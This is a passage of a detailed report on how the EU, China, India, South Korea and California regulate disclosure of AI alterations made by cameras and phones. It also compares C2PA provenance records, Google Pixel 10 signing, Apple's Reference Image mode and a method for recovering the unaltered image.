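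Some industrial devices need no marks under point 87. This exemption applies only if the output is strictly technical, only a limited set of professionals inside the organisations concerned may see it, and the company does not intend it for outsiders. An inspection camera could qualify while its pictures stay with the engineers, but not if the company means to send them to a customer or an insurer.

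Point 88, the most relevant to sound, covers content that a system generates in real time and the user consumes at once, without recording, storing or passing it on. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, but the description also fits a hearing aid that resynthesises speech, or a phone that fills a gap in a call. Such content may be exempt if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that AI generated or manipulated it. The maker can inform them with a notice for the whole session.

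For live sound, this exemption replaces an inaudible mark with a notice people can understand. A hearing-aid wearer might learn more from the notice than the recipient of a photo learns from a watermark. The exemption fits calls less well, because the other speaker's phone may not show a notice, and the sound is no longer fleeting if either person records the call.

### The standard-editing exception

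Article 50(2) contains the exception that matters most to camera makers. As reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the provision does not apply "to the extent" that AI systems perform "an assistive function for standard editing", or where they leave the deployer's input data and their meaning substantially unchanged.

The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, without generating new content. An edit goes too far if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The same three factors help to decide whether an alteration is substantial, along with the format and type of media. The answer "requires a case-specific assessment". Many of the official examples come in pairs, with a mild version of an operation exempt and a stronger one not:

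| Operation | Exempt | Needs a mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light and colour | Minor colour correction, lightening or darkening; turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Extreme changes that alter the meaning; changing a person's skin colour |
| Removing things | Dust spots and red-eye; deleting or obscuring backgrounds | Removing people or objects where this changes the meaning and substance |
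| Faces and bodies | Blurring or pixelating a face | Replacing or substantially modifying a face; altering body shape |
| Filling in | Pixel filling for a new aspect ratio or "enhanced clarity" | Inserting people or objects where this changes the meaning and substance; composites that change how people or events appear |
| Sound | Noise reduction that leaves the meaning unchanged; equalisation | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

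The exempt list also includes technical processing and reconstruction of images inside medical devices.

The Commission decides these cases by what a change does to the message, and gives little weight to where the new material came from. The guidelines therefore exempt the colouring of black-and-white photographs, which is odd because the model has to guess details that the original does not determine, such as the colour of a dress. An engineer would call that a generative alteration. Pixel filling for clarity is also hard to reconcile with the rule that standard editing involves no new content, and makers of generative zoom will cite it.

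Generative noise removal fits both categories, because it reduces noise but can do so by synthesising realistic speech in the speaker's own voice. The maker has a good claim to the exception if every word survives. But the model could change the meaning by turning "can" into "can't", and the maker has no way of knowing which recordings this happens in.

Any test based on meaning has this problem. One wrong digit on a number plate may change everything that matters about a picture, even though it alters far fewer pixels than a repainted lawn, which usually matters to nobody. The significance of a change depends on who looks at the photo and why, which isn't known when the camera saves the file. An editor working on one picture can judge case by case, but a phone maker has to choose a rule in advance.

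The safest rule under this view is to mark every picture in which a generative model ran, unless the maker can show that the model's changes are always minor. The guidelines allow this sorting because, when a system can make both large and small changes, the duty covers only content it has altered substantially, so ordinary shots from the same phone need no mark. The rule will mark some harmless pictures, but the alternative is to build software that judges whether a change affects a picture's meaning, and such software could miss a changed digit that matters.

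The wording about input data is also hard to apply to cameras. It refers to data "provided by the deployer", but a person taking holiday photos isn't a deployer, and the data come from a sensor. The guidelines do not explain what counts as a camera's input. Compared with raw sensor data, every finished photo is heavily altered. A fairer comparison would use the picture just before the generative step. Masud and colleagues' method for recovering that earlier image could let regulators compare it with the finished photo.

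### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The Act does not specify how a company should mark its files. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides those details. More than 187 participants helped draft the Code, which came out in June, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act.

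For images, sound and video, signatories must use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark. One is metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It must include a digital signature that reveals tampering, and a time stamp if the time is available on the device. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content. Metadata can hold more information but is easy to separate from the content. A watermark is harder to remove, so it serves as a backup. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of their output, but Bontcheva and colleagues do not accept these on their own.

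A company signs with a secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the company's marks. This is a particular problem for phones, because camera models often run on the phone itself. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to protect their keys, except where the setting does not allow secure handling, for example when a system runs locally. Makers with secure hardware should still be able to protect the key, but makers of cheaper devices might rely on the exception, leaving their marks easier to forge.

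Signatories must provide a free way to detect their marks, open to the general public if the public may see the content. They must try to preserve a file's existing metadata when their own AI system transforms the file. They may not offer tools meant to defeat machine-readable marks. That ban would not stop Samsung from making its visible watermark easier to remove, an option one of its executives discussed in February.

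For a camera, the optional parts of the Code would be more informative than the compulsory ones. The metadata only has to show whether AI generated or manipulated the content, so it can be identical for a photo with sharper fur and one with an invented number plate. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to record the type of operation, such as object removal, and allow detection tools to show how much of a picture AI changed and where. They also encourage providers to offer users a button that adds a visible label. If makers adopted the first two suggestions, a viewer could disregard the sharpened fur but question the invented number plate. Critics who think labels are useless complain that the word "manipulated" alone doesn't help viewers make this distinction.

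As of 21 September, 95 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list of signatories (2026). They included Google, Microsoft, Lenovo (which owns the Motorola phone business) and Meta (which sells glasses with cameras). Samsung, Apple, Xiaomi, Sony, Canon and Nikon were not on the list.

Absence from the list is not a breach, and some of these companies already mark AI edits. But the European Commission says that companies using other methods will have to show that those methods are adequate, and that each country's authorities will assess them separately. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information. Google's signature has limits too, because the Code applies only to content that Article 50(2) covers, and Google could still argue that a particular camera feature is standard editing and so falls outside it.

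### China, India and South Korea

Three Asian countries put more weight on visible labels. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026.

| Law | Who must label | How visibly | Routine editing |
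| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Providers mark; professional deployers label deep fakes | A mark for software; a visible label for deep fakes | Exempts standard editing and insubstantial changes |
| Chinese measures | Services that generate content; platforms that spread it; users who post it | A visible label where the public might be confused, plus metadata | No express exemption, but visible labels are mainly for services that generate content or significantly alter it |
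| Indian rules | Intermediaries whose tools create the content; large social media platforms, relying partly on users' declarations | A prominent label, plus permanent metadata where feasible | Exempts good-faith enhancement, colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression that do not materially change the meaning |
| South Korean Act | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Notice that AI made the output, which must be clear if the output is hard to distinguish from reality | No express exemption in the Act, which leaves exceptions to a decree |

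The daughter who posts the photo of the roof has no duty to disclose the change in the EU or South Korea. China requires people who post AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, and India requires large platforms to ask their users for such a declaration. Both rules depend on what the user knows, so someone unaware that their phone redrew the roof will honestly say that the photo is not AI-generated.

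China tries to close this gap through metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for a generator's hidden mark and add a visible notice if they find one, if the user declares AI content, or if they detect signs of it themselves. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve and use marks. If a Chinese phone maker marked generative zoom at capture, the daughter's followers could see a notice even if she didn't know that AI had altered the photo.

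China and India wrote their rules mainly for online services, so the rules are a poor fit for a camera that processes photos offline. In India, a phone maker may not count as an intermediary if its software handles pictures only on the owner's device. The EU and South Korean laws cover products more directly. South Korea's penalties are far lower than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

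India's exemption is the closest to Europe's. It covers enhancement and noise reduction unless they materially alter, distort or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning. Indian regulators will therefore face the same question about a wrong digit.

### Labels for edits but not for captures

Some manufacturers already label AI changes, but only those a user requests. Samsung, for example, watermarks pictures edited with Generative Edit. With the Galaxy S25 in 2025, it also began attaching signed Content Credentials to pictures that users create or edit with AI, but not to ordinary photos.

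This practice has a sensible rationale. Someone who opens an editing tool and moves a person across the picture has clearly made something new, and the company knows exactly when it happened. The label is also rare enough to be informative. The practice fits Samsung's distinction between customers who want to capture a moment and those who want to create one.

Opening an editor is a poor sign of whether a picture contains invented content. Samsung's moon processing and its AI zoom run as the phone takes the photo, before the user can open an editor. Samsung does not promise a mark on the file in its explanations of the moon feature. Someone who deliberately removes a litter bin from a street scene therefore gets a watermark, while someone whose phone adds craters to a blurred moon, possibly without their knowledge, may get none.

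Article 50(2) applies to the output of an AI system, whether the system runs at capture or during later editing. A maker that marks only edits therefore needs to show that everything its models do at capture is standard editing or insubstantial. Otherwise the maker may be breaking the law, and its unmarked photos may look more trustworthy than they should beside marked ones.

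## The view that every recording should carry a signed record of its origin

Marking only AI-altered files leaves people to guess about all the others. An unmarked photo may be faithful to what the camera recorded, but it may also have lost its mark or come from a phone whose maker marks only deliberate edits. Supporters of signed records want devices to attach one to every file, showing how it was made, whether or not AI played a part. People would then know the history of any file with a valid record and treat the history of any other file as unknown.

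Google took this approach with the Pixel 10. Most labelling laws sort content into "AI" and "not AI", whereas Lynch and Hanna sort it by whether it comes with verifiable proof of how it was made. Josh Becker, the state senator behind California's 2024 labelling law, later raised a similar concern about the law. In a statement in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), he warned that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, even when neither is true. Researchers have tested this effect in experiments.

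A record signed by the camera might also help rebut a false claim that a genuine video is fake, which the absence of an AI label cannot do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes the "liar's dividend", in which someone exploits general suspicion of AI to make such a claim.

When a phone alters what it records, European law makes its maker decide whether the change is substantial, which depends on who will look at the photo and why. A signed record could instead show that a generative model enlarged the picture 60 times, and leave an insurer or a relative to decide whether that matters. This is probably the best reason to prefer records to labels for such devices, but it holds only if the maker includes such an entry.

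### How a C2PA record works

The C2PA coalition sets the main format for these records, which users see as Content Credentials. Suppose a phone that supports it photographs the distant roof from the earlier example. Its software builds the provenance record as follows:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as when the phone took the photo, with what software and by what kind of process.
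2. It computes a hash of the file's content, a short number that acts as a fingerprint. The common SHA2-256 method produces 256 bits, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. If anyone changes a single pixel, the hash will almost certainly be different.
3. It combines the assertions, the hash and some further information into a "claim". The claim contains a hash of each assertion, so protecting this one short document protects everything it refers to.
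4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer.
6. It adds a time-stamp signed by a time-stamping authority, which shows that the record existed before the certificate expired.

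C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the software that does this the "claim generator". The phone then usually stores the finished record inside the photo file.

A program that opens the photo recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It also looks up the signer on a trust list, because anybody can create a key and sign a file with it. C2PA (2025) describes separate trust lists for signers and for time-stamping authorities, both covered by the coalition's Conformance Program. If the hash doesn't match, the content has changed since signing. A file with a matching hash but an unlisted signer is intact, but readers have no particular reason to believe the statements in its record.

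If the owner later brightens the photo in an app that supports the standard, the app signs a new record and lists the original photo as an "ingredient". The app checks the original's hash when adding the ingredient and records the result, because it does not usually keep the original pixels and nobody can recheck the hash afterwards. A viewer can learn that a phone took the photo and an app brightened it, but cannot see the earlier version.

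The history can also have gaps. If the owner crops the photo in an app that doesn't support the standard, the old hash no longer matches the photo. If she then resaves it in an app that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, although no entry describes it.

C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". A staged photograph, for example, can have a valid record. Generative alteration at capture raises a narrower problem. The camera app signs the photo only after the phone has merged the frames and run any generative model, so the hash protects a digit the model invented just as it protects a recorded one. The record shows the invention only if the maker's software disclosed it in the assertions, and viewers have to trust the maker to have done so accurately.

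### Source types

The most relevant entry is the "digital source type", a standard description of how someone or something produced the content. The terms come from IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for the news industry. The main ones are:

| Source type | Meaning | What a viewer can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital capture | A camera recorded the scene with little further processing | The picture is a fairly direct record of a scene |
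| Computational capture | A camera recorded the scene and an algorithm did extra work, such as merging exposures | A camera took the picture, but software may have changed it a little or a lot |
| Composite | Somebody or some program combined several elements | Parts of the picture may come from different times or places |
| Edited using generative AI | A generative model changed an existing picture | Some of the content is artificial, but the term does not show which part |
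| Generated by AI | A trained model created the picture | There need not have been any scene or camera |

The boundary between digital and computational capture is less clear than it seems. Even a simple camera, which IPTC describes as merely recording what reaches the sensor, estimates two thirds of its colour values.

IPTC added the term "computational capture" in September 2024, mainly to distinguish phones' ordinary processing from pictures created by AI or "edited by AI at a human’s instruction". Generative zoom falls between these descriptions, because a trained model adds new content but the person has only zoomed in and pressed the shutter. One maker could reasonably call the result a computational capture because an algorithm did extra work on a photo, while another could call it a generative edit because a model filled in the lettering. Viewers would draw nearly opposite conclusions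 from the two terms.

Even when a maker uses it correctly, the term "computational capture" is not very informative, because almost every phone merges frames and so the term will apply to almost every phone photo. IPTC could fix this by adding a term for photos in which the camera supplied content from a trained model. C2PA also allows makers to add their own assertions, so a company could record the zoom level and the model used without waiting for IPTC.

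### How the Pixel 10 signs a photo

Anyone who copies a signing key can use it to forge records. The Pixel 10 therefore generates and keeps its keys in the Titan M2, a separate security chip built to resist tampering.

Before issuing a certificate, Google's certification authority uses evidence from the phone's hardware to check that the request comes from a genuine physical device running a certified version of Android, that the camera app is genuine, and that the private key was created inside the security chip. It also checks how recently the owner installed security updates. With these protections, the Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. Forgery is still possible. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture with a record that identified it as an unedited Pixel photo.

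If one key signed all of a person's photos, anyone could connect a picture she posted under her real name with one she posted anonymously. Google therefore uses each key and certificate for only one image, so strangers cannot link photos by comparing keys. The phone requests certificates without identifying the user's account, and Google promises not to log information, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person. Preventing Google itself from linking photos depends partly on the company keeping that promise.

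The phone can also time-stamp signed photos without an internet connection. It keeps a clock in a secure area, separate from the one the user can change, and synchronises it whenever the phone is online. The secure clock keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on.

All of this protects the record from tampering, but what viewers see is much simpler. According to Google's help page, the "How this was made" section in Google Photos shows up to four categories of information, with the name of the company that signed each. An ordinary Pixel 10 photo gets the words "Media captured with a camera". IPTC reported when the phone came out that the underlying source type is computational capture. Google's wording is easier to read, but it leaves out the computational part, which is the one hint that software may have changed the picture.

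Google Photos labels crops and rotations "Edited with non-AI tools". If another company's app recorded an edit without stating whether it used AI, Google Photos displays "May have been edited by AI tools". The web version does not show Content Credentials, including these labels.

To its credit, Google labels generative long-zoom pictures "edited with AI tools" rather than using the broad wording of computational capture, which would obscure the model's role. But the same label appears when an owner removes a bystander with Magic Eraser. On its help page, Google describes the label as a sign of generative edits that create new pixels in Google Photos, and does not mention zoom. Someone who receives a long-zoom picture and looks up the label could easily conclude that the sender had doctored it.

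A more useful record would distinguish what the camera did from what the owner did. It could also specify whether the model worked on the whole frame or only on part of it, such as the area around a sign. C2PA's format can include such details. But if the app shows only "edited with AI tools", most people will learn no more from the detailed record than from an ordinary AI label.

### Which cameras attach records

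Adoption is still patchy. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* surveyed the camera makers on 2 December 2026, the day Sony opened its service to individual photographers. The table combines that survey with the phone makers' announcements.

| Maker | Where | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Pixel 10 phones | On every JPEG photo, without extra payment; Google Photos also displays records attached to videos |
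| Samsung | Galaxy phones, starting with the S25 | On pictures created or edited with AI, but not on ordinary photos |
| Leica | Several cameras | Built in |
| Sony | Ten Alpha and FX cameras, including the Alpha 1 II, Alpha 7 V and FX3 | Paid yearly licence for still photos; video only for news organisations |
| Canon | A system launched in May 2026 | For news organisations |
| Nikon | Z6 III | Suspended in 2025 after a security flaw, and not yet restored |
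| Fujifilm, Panasonic | None yet | Both support the standard but have not released a system |
| Apple | iPhone 18 Pro | Optional Reference Image mode, outside C2PA |

Apple's mode signs data at the sensor under the company's own signature, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains.

Sony's service is the most elaborate. The licence to sign photos costs $24.99 a year, and licence holders can use a free plan with one credit a month for verification reports. Photographers who want to issue reports regularly need a paid plan, which starts at $7.99 a month for 30 credits and brings the total to about $121 a year before tax. A wedding or news photographer might pay this to reassure clients, but few people will pay it for family pictures.

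Sony's cameras record depth information at the moment of capture, which the basic C2PA format does not offer. This information can show that the lens was pointed at a three-dimensional subject and not at a screen. In the Samsung moon test, a depth check could have revealed the monitor, though it would not have shown that the phone added the craters. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* cautions that a report verifies how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true. Stout says that people can still make fakes, but they have to make them in the camera. That restriction offers little reassurance when the camera can invent detail by itself.

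For now, a missing record usually means only that the photo was taken with one of the many devices that don't make them. Suppose that forgers never obtain a valid record. If 5 per cent of genuine photos have one, then 95 per cent of genuine photos and all fakes lack one, so a missing record multiplies the odds that a photo is fake by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If 95 per cent of genuine photos have records, a missing record multiplies the odds by 1/0.05, or 20.

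"Unknown" is therefore a fair description of an unsigned photo only while few cameras sign the photos they take. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which people universally trust unsigned files less. It sensibly suggests that people also consider the source's reputation, but if the standard succeeds, they will have good reason to suspect unsigned photos. That will disadvantage people who own older phones and people who remove a record to protect themselves.

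### California's duty for cameras

California has decided not to leave adoption to manufacturers. In 2024, its legislature first tried to require makers of recording devices to offer provenance records, but the bill, AB 3211, died on the state Senate floor. U.S. senators proposed national provenance standards that same year in the COPIED Act, but in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis still described federal efforts as in their early stages.

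Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 3211, tried again the following year with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor signed on 13 October 2025. It applies to anyone who produces a "capture device" for sale in the state, except companies that only assemble devices. A capture device is one that can record photographs, sound or video. The definition names cameras, phones and voice recorders, and is broad enough to include doorbell cameras and dashcams.

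The duty begins on 1 January 2028 and covers devices that the manufacturer "first produced for sale in the state" on or after that date. This probably refers to new models, in which case a phone launched in 2027 could stay on sale for years without complying. For each device covered, the manufacturer must let the user include a latent disclosure, meaning a machine-readable mark, that contains:

- the name of the manufacturer
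- the name and version number of the device that created or altered the content
- the time and date of its creation or alteration

The device must embed this mark by default, though the word "option" implies that the user can switch it off. A paid licence like Sony's would be hard to reconcile with that default, so Sony may have to include signing in the price of its new models.

These requirements apply only as far as the technology allows, and only in line with widely used specifications adopted by a recognised standards body. The statute does not name C2PA or explicitly require the maker to sign the mark. Ordinary photo metadata has long included the camera model, date and time. A manufacturer could therefore argue that this unsigned metadata, which anybody can edit, already satisfies most of the duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee observed that some devices had embedded certain latent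 disclosures for years.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If courts counted only days, a manufacturer that ignored the duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is trivial for a large phone maker. The total would be far higher if courts also counted each model or each device sold. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under this law, so a person misled by a photo cannot.

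An earlier version of the bill would have required manufacturers to explain the settings when someone first used the recording function, show an indicator whenever the device was adding provenance data, and let other companies' camera apps use the secure hardware. All three requirements were later removed. The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected that the bill "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". Wicks agreed to delay the device duty by two years because the technology for marking some kinds of recording was still developing. For still photos, the objection is weaker now that Google signs every JPEG by default.

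### Whether the maker must admit an alteration

AB 853 does not require a manufacturer to record that its device changed a photo. The list of required data mentions alteration twice, but only in requiring the name of the device that created or altered the content and the time when it did so. An entry reading "Pixel 12, version 1, 3 March 2028, 14:05" would meet both requirements whether the phone had captured the lettering on a sign accurately or generated false lettering.

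A 2026 amendment, SB 1000 (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026), makes this reading more convincing. It revised the separate duties of companies that make generative AI systems. Those companies must now record "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content". The legislature could have added the same requirement to the camera section but left that section unchanged.

The same amendment may still cover some camera makers as makers of generative AI systems. The law used to apply only to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the law now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A phone maker whose zoom uses a diffusion model has a generative system, and anyone in the state can buy the phone, but it is less certain that a model built into a phone counts as "publicly accessible." If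 it does, the company doesn't have until 2028 to comply, because SB 1000 took effect as soon as the governor signed it (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026).

The maker would then need to embed a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. But the law exempts "minor modification", which it defines as a list of operations that includes sharpening, scaling, cropping and changes to colour, as well as "denoising and removal of background noise in audio". It isn't clear whether "denoising" covers pictures or only sound.

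A manufacturer will naturally describe generative zoom as scaling and sharpening. California's statute defines neither word and does not require the result to keep the original's meaning. The European and Indian exceptions depend at least partly on whether a change affects the meaning, so a wrong digit on a number plate could take a photo outside them. California's list is easier for engineers to apply, but it could exempt the same wrong digit because the model produced it while enlarging the picture. Prosecutors could reply that scaling means changing a picture's size, and that generating new letters is something else. That seems the better reading, though a manufacturer could fairly say that the legislature should have been clearer.

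While SB 1000 was before the Assembly, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which sponsored AB 853, raised a concern about the exclusion of minor modifications. It also objected to a change that removed the duty to offer users a visible label. In its view, such labels are still the easiest way for people to find out where content came from.

Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts generative systems designed primarily as assistive technology, which could include a hearing aid that resynthesises speech. Disability Rights California had warned that marking AI-assisted voices could misrepresent disabled people's own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. A company that falsely describes its product as assistive faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the usual amount.

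The weakness of the camera duty is that it serves a plan that assumes cameras produce real content. The Assembly committee summarised California's plan as labelling all generative AI content "fake", labelling much real content "real", and displaying both labels prominently online. A long-zoom photo with invented lettering fits both labels, because it comes from a camera and contains generated content.

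Under a second 2026 amendment, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large platforms must show from January 2027 whether a record identifies content as generated or substantially altered by AI, "or captured by a capture device". If a phone maker records only what the camera section requires, a platform could present the invented sign as captured by a camera. Viewers would then have more reason to trust the sign than if the photo had carried no record.

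## The view that the unaltered recording should be kept and available

The basic case for keeping the original is that viewers can compare it with the altered version and see what changed, without relying on a platform's wording. A label or signed record only indicates that something changed. For example, an insurer who compared two versions of a number plate, one with a grey smudge and the other with six sharp characters, would know that the characters were guesswork.

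Like a detailed signed record, an original lets viewers judge for themselves which changes matter, so the maker does not have to predict which ones will. But someone must still decide which version counts as the original, because software must process sensor data to produce a viewable picture.

Google's Pixel already partly does this by saving the original photo alongside a generative zoom shot. But only the owner has both files, and most owners will send other people the generated version because it is sharper.

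### The call for a proof mode

Human-rights groups were asking for something similar long before cameras contained generative models. About fifteen years ago WITNESS, which supports people who film abuses, repeatedly encountered claims that genuine footage from places such as Syria was fake. It worked with the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, to build capture tools, now called ProofMode, and argued that every camera should have a "proof mode" or "eyewitness mode". Sam Gregory of WITNESS recounts this history in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). The groups spoke to several large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, but "were too early".

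The designers of proof modes wanted to defend true pictures against false denials, and they assumed that the camera recorded the scene accurately. Generative processing at capture makes such denials more plausible, because part of the picture may be invented. A proof mode now has to show both that the camera added nothing and that nobody tampered with the file later.

### How Apple Reference Image works

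Apple introduced such a mode in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) explained the design in a post on its security blog, and Gregory, whom the company briefed before the launch, adds some details. The process runs as follows:

1. In the factory, each camera sensor generates its own signing key and never releases the private half. Apple certifies the public half and records which sensor and which security chip belong to the same phone.
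2. The owner switches the feature on in the phone's settings, then selects Reference mode in the camera app before taking the picture.
3. The sensor restarts in a special state that prevents its own software from changing pixel values.
4. The sensor signs the pixel data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives them.
5. The phone's security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting and focal length. These cannot alter the pixels.
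6. The phone adds two signed time-stamps, one from before the shot and one from after it, and stores the whole bundle as a "digital negative".
7. If the owner later chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data on them. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and chip come from the same phone. They then turn the data into a viewable picture.
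8. Apple signs the result, with the same signature for every reference image.

The owner gets an ordinary photo to edit at will and a fixed reference image. Apple's Photos app shows the two together, and other companies can add the same comparison to their apps.

A C2PA camera normally signs the finished picture, whereas Apple's sensor signs before any AI model could have run. Signing at the sensor also defeats an attacker who inserts false pixel data between the sensor and the rest of the phone, or who takes control of the operating system.

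But signed raw measurements must still be developed into a picture before people can look at them, and whoever develops them could change them. Apple moved the developing to its servers for this reason. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the company's list of processing steps, which includes demosaicing, tone mapping and compression, and its promise that experts can examine the software. A reference image is therefore processed, but outsiders can check that the software applies modest corrections and doesn't invent lettering.

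The time-stamps give a range instead of a single moment. Because a phone's own clock is easy to change, the phone fetches a signed time token from Apple, on average every 15 minutes. The last token before the shot proves that the photo was taken after it, and a token fetched after the shot proves that the photo already existed by then. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), an offline phone can add the second token later. The range then widens, so a photographer who spends two days offline can prove only that the picture was taken at some point in those two days, which may not be enough to settle a dispute about who was where on a particular evening.

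Apple's servers also give each picture a confidence score, based on whether the data look like the output of a real Apple sensor. If Apple discovers a fraud, it can revoke one picture or every picture from a given sensor. Gregory points out that the score comes from an AI model whose workings Apple keeps secret. He accepts this because publishing the details would help attackers. The secrecy means that outsiders can inspect the software that develops a picture but not the model that may help decide whether to revoke it.

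### Screens, telephoto shots and everyday photos

A reference image proves that light reached a sensor, but that light could have come from a monitor. Apple's post does not make clear whether the fraud check looks for photographed screens. Gregory calls photographing a screen a common attack and says that specialist capture apps have guarded against it for some time. InfoQ reported that developers raised the same objection online. In the Samsung moon test, a reference image would have shown a smudge with no craters, which would have revealed what the phone added but not that the moon was on a monitor. Sony's depth check would have revealed the monitor but not the added detail, so a camera would need both features to catch both kinds of falsehood.

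On the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple offers Reference mode only on the main camera, so the ultra-wide camera and the telephoto camera, which has 8x optical zoom, cannot produce a reference image. A rival that copied Apple's design, including this restriction, would exclude long-zoom photos, which include many of the shots for which an original matters most.

The owner must also turn on Apple's reference mode before taking the photo, because it is off by default. 9to5Mac examined a test version and found that the proof cannot be added later to a photo taken normally. A journalist on assignment will remember to switch modes, but a tenant who photographs a damp wall may not learn for months that the landlord disputes the picture, when it is too late to add the proof. The mode is therefore less useful to the people a disclosure duty mainly protects, who do not expect their photos to be challenged.

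### Relying on Apple

One reader of Schneier (2026), *Apple's Verified Photography System*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, fairly summed up the design by saying that Apple, rather than a photographer or an institution, will vouch for a picture after its owner has uploaded it. If Apple closed the service, owners would have no official way to turn undeveloped negatives into reference images. Finished reference images should last longer, since TechSpot reports that their signature combines RSA, an established method, with a newer one designed to resist quantum computers.

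Another reader worried that an authority could persuade or force Apple to declare a journalist's phone compromised, which would make all the journalist's reference images suspect at once. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and Apple needs some way to revoke forgeries. But the same tool could be used to discredit genuine pictures, and a viewer who sees that Apple has revoked a picture may not be able to tell why.

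Apple presents its system as an improvement on C2PA, saying that systems based on the standard attach information after capture, that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits can go unnoticed, and that records can tie a picture to a public identity. The last criticism applies less to Google's Pixel than to some other cameras, because the Pixel uses a fresh key and certificate for every photo. Another of Schneier's readers thought that Apple could have done all this within C2PA instead of using a separate format, and kept the advantages of an open standard, such as letting different companies' products work together.

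A C2PA record can list the steps between a capture and the finished picture, while a reference image shows the scene before any of those steps. Somebody comparing Apple's two versions can see that a lamp post has disappeared but not which program removed it. A maker could sensibly offer both. It may have to do so in California, because the state's 2028 duty for cameras calls for a machine-readable mark by default, which a mode that starts switched off cannot provide.

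Many people cannot yet use the feature. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) cited unspecified "regulatory requirements" for leaving out China. It also said that iPhone 18 Pro models in the EU would not be able to capture reference images at launch, although people there can develop and view them. MacTechNews' *Echtheitsbeweis bei Fotos* noted that Apple gave no reason for the European restriction. The restriction meant that at launch people in the EU, which has a law on marking altered pictures, could not use the best-known consumer tool for proving that a picture is unaltered.

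### An original inside the photo file

A camera could automatically keep the picture from just before the generative step. In April 2026, Masud and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Samsung designed a way to do this. The camera already has the earlier picture at the moment of capture, but storing a second full photo would take up space. Their method instead stores a very small neural network that can work backwards from the finished photo to the earlier one.

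The network has two parts. Call the earlier picture x and the finished one y. An encoder, Φ, describes each pixel of y and its surroundings in 64 numbers. A decoder, Θ, takes those numbers and the pixel's position and predicts how much the generative step changed that pixel. Subtracting the prediction from the finished photo gives an estimate of the earlier one:

x̂ = y − Θ(position, Φ(y)).

The researchers train the encoder in advance for one kind of processing, such as enlarging text or brightening a dark scene. The camera then tunes the decoder to each new photo while it still has x to compare with. The encoder takes 127 KB and the decoder 53 KB, and the camera saves all 180 KB inside an ordinary JPEG or HEIC file. Anyone who has the file can run the network without the camera or the generative model. Training uses only pixel error, which does little to reward invented detail.

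In the paper's examples, this method recovers the altered number plate, face and QR code. In other examples, a model turned "GQB" on a plate into "608", "mail" into "mall" and a brown eye into a green one. The researchers picked some of these examples by hand.

The paper measures average accuracy in decibels, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and MSE is the average squared error, the ratio is

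PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Higher scores are better. Three extra decibels mean roughly half the squared error, and ten mean a tenth. The table compares the stored network with a much larger 64 MB network that estimates the earlier picture from the finished photo alone. The figures in brackets give the typical error per pixel for each score, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Test pictures | With the stored network | Without stored data |
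| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged photos | 32.96 dB (5.7) | 32.25 dB (6.2) |
| Enlarged text | 31.26 dB (7.0) | 27.22 dB (11.1) |
| Brightened dark scenes | 36.34 dB (3.9) | 23.04 dB (18.0) |

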